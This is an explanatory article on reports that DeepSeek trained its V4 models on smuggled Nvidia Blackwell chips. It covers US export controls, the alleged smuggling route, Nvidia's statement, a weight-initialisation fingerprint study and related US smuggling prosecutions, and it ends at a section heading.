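# The report that DeepSeek trained models on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips

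## What The Information reported and how Nvidia and DeepSeek responded

On 10 December 2025, the technology news site The Information published *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*. Six unnamed people told the site that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was developing its next major model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips smuggled into China in violation of US export rules. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of smuggling by the route the article described. DeepSeek did not respond.

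DeepSeek, owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. It lets anyone download its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. US policy is based on the assumption that a shortage of advanced chips will slow Chinese AI, so which chips DeepSeek uses for training matters more than it would for most companies.

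### Blackwell, Hopper and the export rules

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting billions of weights so that the model predicts text better. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition that can run in parallel, which Nvidia's data-center chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), are built to do. One chip is far too small for a large model, so developers connect thousands, and the speed of the links between chips can limit training as much as the speed of the chips.

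Nvidia has sold Blackwell chips since late 2024. They followed the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H800. A Blackwell chip joins two large pieces of silicon in one package and has 208 billion transistors, according to Nvidia; Tom's Hardware gives 80 billion for the H100 and H200. Nvidia's figures show the original Blackwell chip performing 10 quadrillion operations a second, five times as many as an H100 or H200, but they compare Blackwell using four-bit numbers with Hopper using eight-bit numbers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited in Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), put Blackwell at about 1.5 times the speed of an H200 for training and five times for running finished models.

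Headlines usually call the chips "banned", which is shorthand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the export controls, requires a license to send such chips to China. In December 2025 it reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, so applicants could expect a refusal. The same presumption covered companies based in China wherever they wanted the chips delivered, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by ordering Blackwells for a subsidiary in Malaysia.

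In August 2025, President Trump suggested he might allow sales of a scaled-down Blackwell chip to China, then reversed himself. In November he said of Blackwell chips on the television program *60 Minutes* that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States". S&P Global (2025) reported that the remark left industry and policy experts unsure whether data centers in allied Asian countries could still buy the chips. On 8 December, two days before The Information's report, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25%. *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* (Boak, 2025) reported that the deal did not include Blackwell or its successor, Rubin.

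The announcement did not change any rules the day it was made. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 to case-by-case review and kept the presumption of denial for faster chips. Among other limits, it caps memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes per second, which the B200, the basic Blackwell data-center chip, exceeds at about 8,000.

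### DeepSeek's earlier hardware and its reasons to want Blackwell

DeepSeek had been fairly open about the machines behind its earlier work. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company said it had trained DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s, eight to a server. The H800 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy an earlier version of the US rules. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explained that the link between chips inside a server ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, and that DeepSeek's engineers designed the model around that limit. Their network design had room for 16,384 chips, but they wrote that they stopped at just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". High-Flyer also had about 10,000 older Nvidia chips, which it had acquired by 2021, before the controls.

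The first reason given for why DeepSeek would want Blackwell chips is computing power. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published about a week before The Information's report, the company conceded that its model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had trained with less computation. It planned to close the gap by scaling up pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns from bulk text. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* treated this as a sign that DeepSeek expected better access to chips. That seems like weak evidence, since the plan doesn't name a chip and most AI developers intend to scale up.

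The Information gave the number of chips only as "several thousand." If there were 3,000, at 1.5 times the training speed of an H200, they would do the work of 4,500 H200s. That is a little over twice DeepSeek-V3's cluster if an H800 counts as a full H200, which overstates the H800's performance. The chips would have made a significant difference to DeepSeek, but Zhao and colleagues described companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba as running clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips.

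Another reason involves sparse attention. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small component that needs little computation first scores the earlier tokens, and the main model then attends only to the 2,048 that score highest, or about one in 64 at the model's full length of 128,000 tokens. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, Blackwell has specialized hardware that speeds up this technique, and the chips were reportedly essential for the coming model. The Asia Business Daily, also citing The Information, reported that DeepSeek was having trouble applying sparse attention to a larger model. Blackwell does not seem essential for sparse attention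 itself, since DeepSeek measured DeepSeek-V3.2's running costs on H800s, which are Hopper chips. The DeepSeek-V3.2 paper does not settle whether the technique works well enough on Hopper for a much larger model.

In June 2025, The Information reported that a shortage of Nvidia chips in China might hold back the spread of DeepSeek's next model. In August, it reported that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its models on Huawei chips, after the government pressed Chinese companies to buy local. According to other August reports cited by Tom's Hardware, Huawei's servers could not handle the training and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* relayed a similar, later account from The Wall Street Journal, in which DeepSeek got poor results on Huawei and other Chinese chips, then switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips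 for some of the training. These problems would give DeepSeek a motive to use smuggled Blackwells, and an equally good motive to rent them abroad.

### Six people and a paywall

The Information's article is paywalled, and only its two opening paragraphs are free to read. According to them, six people "with knowledge of the matter" said DeepSeek was developing its next major model with several thousand Blackwell chips, obtained through a scheme that sends the chips to data centers in permitted countries, dismantles the servers and imports the equipment into China in pieces. Most of the other details in circulation reached the public through other outlets' summaries, including those about Southeast Asia, shell companies, suitcases, false customs papers and a preference for smaller servers.

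The summaries also differ on where the data centers were. The Decoder, The Asia Business Daily and Tom's Hardware place them in Southeast Asia, while Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) places them in "unspecified countries". Stories that repeat The Information's report don't independently confirm it, and some later ones are summaries of summaries. Chang's *Nvidia says no concrete evidence yet in alleged DeepSeek GPU smuggling case* (2025) took its details about shell companies and suitcases from Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware, which were citing The Information.

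The Information cited six sources for its report, a fair number and twice as many as for its Huawei story in August. But "knowledge of the matter" could describe a DeepSeek engineer, a smuggler, a rival or an official, and the phrase doesn't establish whether all six could vouch for both the chips and the route. Neither the opening paragraphs nor the summaries mention an invoice, a serial number or a photograph, and the site published no documents that an outsider could check. The byline is "The Information Staff", with no reporter's name, though that may mean little because the site signed two further DeepSeek stories the same way in 2026.

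The Information has reported on chip smuggling before. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, written for the site, describes a Chinese appliance company's order for 300 eight-chip H100 servers, worth $120 million. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee says the site's journalists interviewed participants in eight H100 smuggling networks in 2024, and that each network provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. This record is a reason to take the DeepSeek report seriously, but it is not evidence about DeepSeek.

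### The alleged route

Put together from the article's opening and the summaries, the route runs like this.

1. **Purchase.** A buyer orders Nvidia servers for a data center in a country where the sale is legal. In the Tom's Hardware version the buyers are shell companies, firms that exist mainly on paper.
2. **Installation.** The buyer sets up a real data center with real chips. The Decoder has Nvidia or its partners installing and testing the equipment.
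3. **Inspection.** Someone checks that the servers are where the paperwork puts them. For Bloomberg Law that was the companies developing the server equipment; for Tom's Hardware it was contractors whom the server makers sent.
4. **Dismantling.** After the inspectors leave, the smugglers take the servers apart. This step is in the article's own opening.
5. **Shipment.** The equipment enters China in pieces, which the article's opening also includes. The Decoder adds false customs declarations. Tom's Hardware has the servers crossing the border in suitcases, which can only be true of components, since an assembled server of this kind is much too big.
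6. **Reassembly.** Workers rebuild the systems at Chinese sites, according to The Decoder.

Up to the third step, the scheme can look to an inspector just like a lawful sale, because the site and the chips are real. In December 2024, The Information had described a different trick, which Allen also recounted. Smugglers who had already sent their servers to China copied the serial numbers onto other servers to show to inspectors. An inspector could catch the copied labels by looking closely at the hardware, but catching the scheme in the DeepSeek report would take a second visit or a way to check remotely that the chips had not been moved.

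According to The Asia Business Daily, the sources said that DeepSeek had acquired Nvidia chips through indirect channels for two years. Blackwell had been on sale for only about one year, so the earlier chips must have been Hopper or older. It is unclear whether they came by the same route.

The servers come in two main forms. The smaller, such as the HGX B200, holds eight Blackwell chips and, in the Super Micro machine that TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) describes, two ordinary Intel processors. The larger, the GB200 NVL72, is a rack of 72 tightly linked chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that such systems weigh two tons and so could not end up in China, but Zuhair's *NVIDIA's GB200 "AI Servers" Are Reportedly Being Smuggled Into China* cited reports that they had. The weight argument is much weaker for the smaller servers,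 which the smugglers and their clients reportedly preferred because they are easier to move and maintain.

Smuggling 3,000 chips would take either 375 eight-chip servers or about 42 racks of 72 chips each. The servers would mean many more items to ship, but a few people can unload, strip and rebuild each one, and losing one at the border means losing eight chips instead of 72. Digitimes reported Chinese grey-market prices in 2025 of roughly $420,000 to $490,000 for a system with eight B200s, which would put the cost of 375 systems at $158 million to $184 million.

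Eight-chip servers perform worse because they lack the 72-chip rack's fast links between servers. Zhao and colleagues had calculated that these links could raise the theoretical maximum output of a model like DeepSeek-V3 from about 67 tokens a second to about 1,200. Rebuilding the servers is also difficult. The Information reported separately that OpenAI and Meta struggled to get Blackwell servers running reliably, even with Nvidia's help. The route is therefore technically possible, but it is laborious and reduces performance.

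### What Nvidia said, and DeepSeek's silence

Nvidia gave several outlets the same statement. It said it hadn't "seen any substantiation or received tips" of "phantom datacenters", sites built to deceive Nvidia and its server makers, then taken apart, smuggled and rebuilt elsewhere. It said such smuggling seemed "far-fetched" but promised to pursue any tip.

Some headlines, such as Alleyne's (2025) *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'*, presented Nvidia's statement as a flat denial. The statement is narrower than that. It addresses one method of smuggling, and even there Nvidia described only its own information and gave an opinion about plausibility. It does not mention DeepSeek, and it does not deny that there are Blackwells in China or that DeepSeek has some. A Gizmodo writer called it "a very specific denial" at the time. The narrow wording is not very revealing, though,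 because reporters had asked about a specific scheme and no company can prove that none of its chips has been diverted.

The absence of tips is weak evidence against smuggling because the people who would know about it are the buyers, the crews who strip the servers, the carriers and the customer in China, and nearly all of them would be reporting themselves. Inspectors would have left before the servers were stripped. Nvidia could therefore have received no tips whether or not the scheme was running. Checking whether servers sold into the region were still in place would have provided much stronger evidence. Nvidia did not claim to have done this, though Reuters reported around then that the company was developing a feature to track the location of Blackwell chips.

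DeepSeek did not respond to The Information's request for comment, according to The Asia Business Daily. It also did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's, according to Bergen in *China's DeepSeek uses banned Nvidia chips for AI model*. The silence supports neither side, because confirming the story would have exposed the suppliers and denying it would have raised the question of which chips the new model was training on.

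### Four separate claims

The headline version, that DeepSeek trained on smuggled Blackwells, runs together several claims that could be true or false separately.

The claim about use is that DeepSeek developed a model on Blackwell chips. Later evidence mostly concerns this claim, including a US official's statement in February 2026, which ARY News covered in *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, and a study that looked for a hardware fingerprint in DeepSeek's published weights.

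The Information reported that the chips were in China. DeepSeek's use of Blackwell chips would not by itself establish that, because a company can train a model remotely on chips in another country.

The report claims that the chips went through a data center that passed inspection and was then dismantled. Even if they didn't, DeepSeek could have Blackwells in China that it bought from a grey-market dealer who got them some other way.

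The last claim is that Nvidia knew about the smuggling, or should have known. The Information's opening paragraphs do not make this claim, and the scheme described in the summaries depends on fooling the inspectors. Showing that Nvidia knew would require a tip, a record or a witness inside the company. Whether it should have known depends on what a careful seller would have checked after the installation was signed off, which Nvidia's statement does not cover.

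## Evidence since the report that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips

The first support for The Information's report came on 23 February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official, whom Reuters did not name, said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. The official thought the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, according to the Reuters story, which ARY News carried. Nearly nine months later, an outside researcher found traces of Blackwell hardware in the model's published weights.

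### The official's statement

The official would not say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The statement therefore supports the claim that DeepSeek used the chips and, more tentatively, the claim about where they were, but not the claim about how they got there. Nvidia, which had called the alleged smuggling scheme far-fetched in December, declined to comment. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to politicizing trade, but in the remarks Reuters quoted, it did not address whether DeepSeek had the chips.

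Reuters called the statement confirmation by the US government. The statement probably deserves more weight than another anonymous industry source would, because a senior official may have seen intelligence that reporters can't get. But the official offered nothing outsiders could check, and the statement may not be independent of The Information's report, because the government could have heard the story from some of the same six people.

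The official also said the US expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. That prediction made the accusation harder to test, because a lack of indicators could mean either that DeepSeek had removed them or that it had trained the model on other chips. Around the same time, Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reported that DeepSeek had not given Nvidia or AMD early access to the model. Chipmakers normally get early access so that they can tune their software, and Huawei did get it. Reuters could not establish why DeepSeek made this decision, which is weak evidence about training because the tuning is for running a finished model.

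### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April 2026 in two sizes, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion.

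For V3, DeepSeek had disclosed which chip it used, how many it used, and the total computing time, which Allen quoted as 2,788,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). That total was in the V3 paper's abstract. The abstract and introduction of *DeepSeek-V4* give the sizes of the models and the amount of training text, but not the training chip, the number of chips or the GPU-hours.

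The V4 paper does mention hardware when it describes a method for running computation and communication between chips at the same time. DeepSeek wrote that it had "validated" the method on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors, with speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general inference (running a finished model). DeepSeek didn't specify in that passage which generation of Nvidia chip it had used. Testing the method on Huawei's chips also doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on them.

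One suggestive detail of V4's design is its use of four-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips can calculate with directly and Hopper chips cannot. DeepSeek stores the weights of V4's experts as four-bit numbers and uses four-bit arithmetic in the step of sparse attention that scores earlier tokens. But four-bit weights take up less memory on any chip, and DeepSeek noted that multiplying four-bit by eight-bit numbers was no faster on existing hardware than using eight-bit numbers throughout. A company without Blackwells could have made the same choice to benefit its users.

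### How starting values can identify a chip

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofit Unemployment Labs published the new technical evidence in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by its leader, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher. DePue worked entirely from weights that DeepSeek and other companies had published, and had no leaked documents or inside sources.

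Before training starts, a program gives every weight a starting value. The values look random, but they come from an algorithm that always produces the same numbers from the same input, called the seed. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains how the chip affects the starting values. A GPU fills in the weights in parallel, using up to 2,048 threads on each of its processor cores. The seed determines each thread's sequence of numbers, and the threads fill in the row of weights in rotation.

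An H800 has 132 cores and so 270,336 threads. Thread 1 sets the first weight in the row and, after every other thread has set one, weight 270,337. A B200 has 148 cores and 303,104 threads, so a thread that the H800 doesn't have sets weight 270,337, and thread 1 sets its second weight at 303,105. Both chips use the same lists of numbers, but from weight 270,337 on they assign those numbers to different weights.

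Training then changes some weights more than others. Some, such as those for words that never appear in the training text, stay almost exactly at their starting values. The others keep a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values, according to Unemployment Labs.

A weak relationship is enough because there are so many weights. Suppose someone compares a million trained weights with a million guessed starting values. If the guess is wrong, the correlation will usually be within about 0.001 of zero (one sigma), because chance fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of values compared. A true correlation of only 0.05 would be 50 sigma above zero.

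DePue did not know the seeds and had to search about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern. DePue then tested that combination, without adjusting it, on weights kept out of the search. For V4-Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DePue also confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips.

The search covered six trillion of the about 18 billion billion values a 64-bit seed can take. It presumably worked because engineers tend to choose small, memorable seeds. A company that wanted to hide its hardware could pick a seed at random.

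### The results and the checks

The study matched the three DeepSeek models to three different layouts.

| Chips | Cores | Threads | Matching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

The method cannot distinguish between chips with the same number of cores, so the V3 result is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s but does not rule out H100s.

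A search this large will always turn up some strong matches by chance. The probability that a random comparison exceeds *z* sigma falls off roughly as e^(−z²/2). With *N* comparisons, the strongest chance match should be near the value of *z* where N × e^(−z²/2) = 1, which is z = √(2 ln N). For 6 trillion comparisons, that is about 7.7 sigma. Unemployment Labs likewise expected the strongest chance match to reach about 8 sigma. Its strongest result for each of the six Chinese models it matched to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test it reported reached 20 sigma.

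Those figures rule out luck, but not a mistaken assumption about what produces the layout. The best check for such a mistake is to test the method on models whose hardware is already known. DePue did this for 24 models, and the results matched what the developer had said every time. If those models were a random sample, 24 matches out of 24 would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. The most relevant of them is probably Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia said that one phase of its training used the GB200, and the method found 152 cores, the same as for V4-Pro.

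The method also does not identify every model as trained on Blackwell. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. The weights of Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which the company says it trained on a different kind of chip, had no Nvidia fingerprint.

DePue found one other way to produce the Blackwell layouts. AMD's MI300X, which also needs a US license for export to China, distributes the numbers in the same way when it runs with 148 or 152 of its processing units switched on. But the two companies' chips differ slightly in how they carry out one calculation. Owen reports that the study compared 377 values in V4-Flash for which the two makes give different results, and that 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD.

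The same test was inconclusive for V4-Pro, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the smaller V4-Flash. Unemployment Labs thinks it very unlikely that DeepSeek used AMD chips for V4-Pro, since it would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. That seems right, especially as V4-Flash came out in the same month and had a definite Nvidia match.

### How many chips V4 needed

Two numbers from DeepSeek's own paper are enough for a rough estimate of V4-Pro's training computation. For each token, every active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all:

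6 × 49 billion active weights × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Unemployment Labs estimated that the run used 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, assuming that it lasted two to three months and that the chips achieved 35% of their maximum speed. Those figures imply a maximum of about 2 quadrillion operations a second for each chip, which is plausible for training with sixteen-bit numbers. Nvidia's figure of 10 quadrillion is for four-bit numbers, and the speed roughly halves each time the numbers double in length, to 5 quadrillion for eight-bit numbers and 2.5 quadrillion for sixteen-bit numbers.

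A chip running at 35% of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 7 × 10¹⁴, so the job takes about 160,000 chip-days. The study's estimate falls between the roughly 1,800 chips needed to finish in 90 days and the 2,700 needed to finish in 60. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, for which DeepSeek had disclosed 2,048.

That is reassuring, but the estimate is still uncertain. If DeepSeek did most of the computation with eight-bit numbers, as it had for V3, the chips' maximum speed would double and half as many might be enough. A shorter training run would need more chips. The study's full range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000 chips, and Owen notes that the study gives its estimates of size with little confidence. For V4-Flash, the same assumptions as above give roughly 740 to 980 chips over six to eight weeks, somewhat below the study's best estimate of 1,000 to 1,500.

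The Information had reported "several thousand" chips. The estimate for V4-Pro alone is at the low end of that. But the two models matched different kinds of Blackwell, which suggests that DeepSeek used two separate groups of machines, and the study's best estimates for the two add up to between 3,000 and 4,000. This total agrees fairly well with The Information's figure, and DePue's inputs did not come from The Information's sources. The agreement is weak evidence, however, because training a model of this size would take thousands of Blackwells however DeepSeek obtained them.

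### From starting values to training

DePue announced the result more boldly than the study supports. In a post on X, reproduced in PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), DePue claimed "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four top Chinese labs had built their newest models on Blackwell. In the study, DePue wrote that the fingerprint shows how the weights were created and supports, "without proving", the inference that the models were also trained on Blackwell. PC Format, a Polish magazine, described the evidence as circumstantial, while Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called it strong.

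A few Blackwell chips could create a model's starting values, and thousands of Hoppers could then train it. The study found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code is built on weights that match Hopper but contains a small part that matches the B200 or B300, so Moonshot evidently used more than one kind of chip on it.

For V4, the simpler explanation is that DeepSeek trained the models on the same kinds of chips it used to create their starting values. A training program normally creates these values as its first step, on the machines that will do the rest of the training. The result would be misleading only if DeepSeek created the starting values for both models on Blackwells, of two different kinds, and then moved both to older hardware. It's hard to see why a company short of computing power would do that, whether it had thousands of Blackwells or only a few. Together with the official's statement,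 which predates the study and probably rests on different evidence, this makes it very likely that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips for V4.

### Where the chips were

The fingerprint would be the same whether the chips were in Malaysia, Thailand or Texas. Unemployment Labs matched Moonshot's Kimi K3 to the same layout as V4-Pro. The US government said in July that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026). K3's weights could not show which of these systems were used to train it.

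DeepSeek could also have rented its Blackwells. The Commerce Department announced rules to close the "remote access loophole" only on 16 November 2026 (Wright 2026, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*), seven months after V4 came out. If DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on rented chips abroad, The Information correctly identified the hardware but was wrong about the smuggling, and DeepSeek may not have broken any US rule.

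The evidence that DeepSeek's chips were in China therefore still rests on The Information's six sources and the official who named Inner Mongolia. DePue's study makes the official slightly more credible because it supports the claim that DeepSeek used Blackwells, which outsiders can now test. But the government could have known this and still been wrong about where the chips were, and the official said only that they were likely in Inner Mongolia.

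General evidence of smuggling also makes the location more plausible. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. Euronews reported in *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026) that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had admitted to the Senate that smuggling takes place. Neither source is specifically about DeepSeek.

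The study's result for V4-Pro fits the alleged smuggling route poorly. The smugglers and their clients reportedly preferred eight-chip servers, but V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia usually sells in 72-chip racks. Its estimated 2,000 to 2,500 chips would fill 28 to 35 of those racks. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, which are sold in eight-chip servers, and the number of chips estimated for it would fill 125 to 188 of them.

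Smugglers may still have gotten racks into China, since there were already reports of GB200 systems arriving there, and the preference for smaller servers may apply more to the trade in general than to DeepSeek's supply. Or DeepSeek may have used smuggled servers for V4-Flash and rented racks abroad for V4-Pro. In that case, The Information's sources could have described real smuggled chips, even though DeepSeek trained its largest model on machines that never entered China.

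## Smuggling prosecutions and Blackwell hardware traced to China

Two days before The Information's report, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors in such cases have to set out who bought the hardware, where it went and who lied about it. Outsiders can compare those details with the route DeepSeek allegedly used, although the details can't show which chips DeepSeek used. By December 2026 there were several such cases, and Bloomberg had found loan documents that place Blackwell hardware in Shanghai.

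### Relabelled chips in the Houston case

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, dated 8 December 2025, describes guilty pleas and new charges. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and Hsu's company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. The scheme received more than $50 million in funding from China. CyberScoop reported that Hsu received the payments through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore.

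Prosecutors have charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, with conspiring to smuggle goods. They have charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, with conspiring to break the export controls. According to the criminal complaint against Yuan (Department of Justice, 2025), that conspiracy began in November 2023.

According to the complaint against Gong, front buyers said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license. Workers at American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers listed the chips as generic computer parts. An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse, according to CyberScoop. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the mislabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company and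 agreed to tell them not to mention China.

Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. On the day the department announced the case, President Trump announced the sale of H200s to approved Chinese customers, which complicated their trial. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that the judge, Kenneth Hoyt, had ordered prosecutors to hand over private White House papers on that policy and had suggested that a refusal would justify dismissing the case. Hoyt withdrew the demand in mid-June 2026, in an order that also delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) still described the relabelling as an allegation.

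This route doesn't look much like the one in the DeepSeek report. The chips were Hoppers, and the smugglers disguised them before they left the United States, so there was no foreign data center to inspect. The one real similarity is that some of the hardware travelled in pieces. In February 2025, investigators in Atlanta seized a shipment of GPU baseboards, the circuit boards that hold the chips inside a server.

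According to the release, Gong and Yuan conspired with employees of an unnamed "China-based AI technology company". The Wire China reported that later court papers identified the company that had wanted many of the chips. If it had been DeepSeek, that would probably be well known by now.

### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

The charges that prosecutors unsealed in Manhattan on 19 March 2026 are much closer to The Information's story. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro who was then on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", but *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on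 Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed the company's connection and noted that it is not a defendant.

According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers as if for the company's own use. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

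The release doesn't specify which chips those servers contained. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, reported that the indictment lists the B200, H100 and H200 as controlled. This suggests that some of the servers contained Blackwells but doesn't establish how many. At the highest grey-market price that Digitimes reported for a server with eight B200s, $510 million would buy about 1,040 servers, or more than 8,000 chips. A single network could apparently have moved more hardware in a few weeks than The Information says DeepSeek obtained.

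The March indictment alleges that the defendants deceived inspectors by filling the storage sites with thousands of dummies, physical copies of the servers that did not work. When Super Micro audited Company-1's purchases in August 2025, the real servers had already left for China. EconoTimes reports that the auditors recorded 2,107 servers.

The conspirators alledgedly tried to deceive the US government in the same way. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto dummies before a Commerce Department inspection. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December 2025, eight days after The Information's report and Nvidia's reply that "phantom datacenters" seemed far-fetched. It also says Sun posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions. The release describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection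 but does not say whether it worked.

The case makes several parts of the reported route more believable, including a Southeast Asian buyer that was partly a front and an inspection that found nothing wrong. It also matches the use of copied serial numbers that The Information described in December 2024, which is some evidence that the site's sources on smuggling are generally reliable. But the indictment doesn't describe anyone building a data center and then dismantling it. In the indictment, the servers had already gone to China, apparently boxed and intact, and the auditors saw fakes.

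Passing an audit with dummies in a warehouse, as in the Super Micro case, is much cheaper than installing thousands of real chips, running them and stripping them out again. The more expensive method would only make sense if somebody was going to switch the machines on, because dummies would fail that test. According to The Decoder's summary of the DeepSeek report, Nvidia or its partners did install and test the equipment, so the two accounts are compatible, but the Super Micro case doesn't directly support the claim that the equipment was dismantled.

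Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, after first pleading not guilty. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. One participant has therefore admitted the core of the scheme, though a guilty plea to a conspiracy doesn't confirm every detail in an indictment. EconoTimes reports that Sun must also provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and that sentencing is due in September 2027.

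Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. The trial was originally set for November 2026. Rubenfeld (2026) reported a delay to March 2027 in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, and EconoTimes has since given a date of 3 May. Chang is still a fugitive. Fortune (2026) reported that Super Micro dismissed some employees after an internal investigation. The company has also received subpoenas from a grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

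### The other cases, and whether any involves DeepSeek

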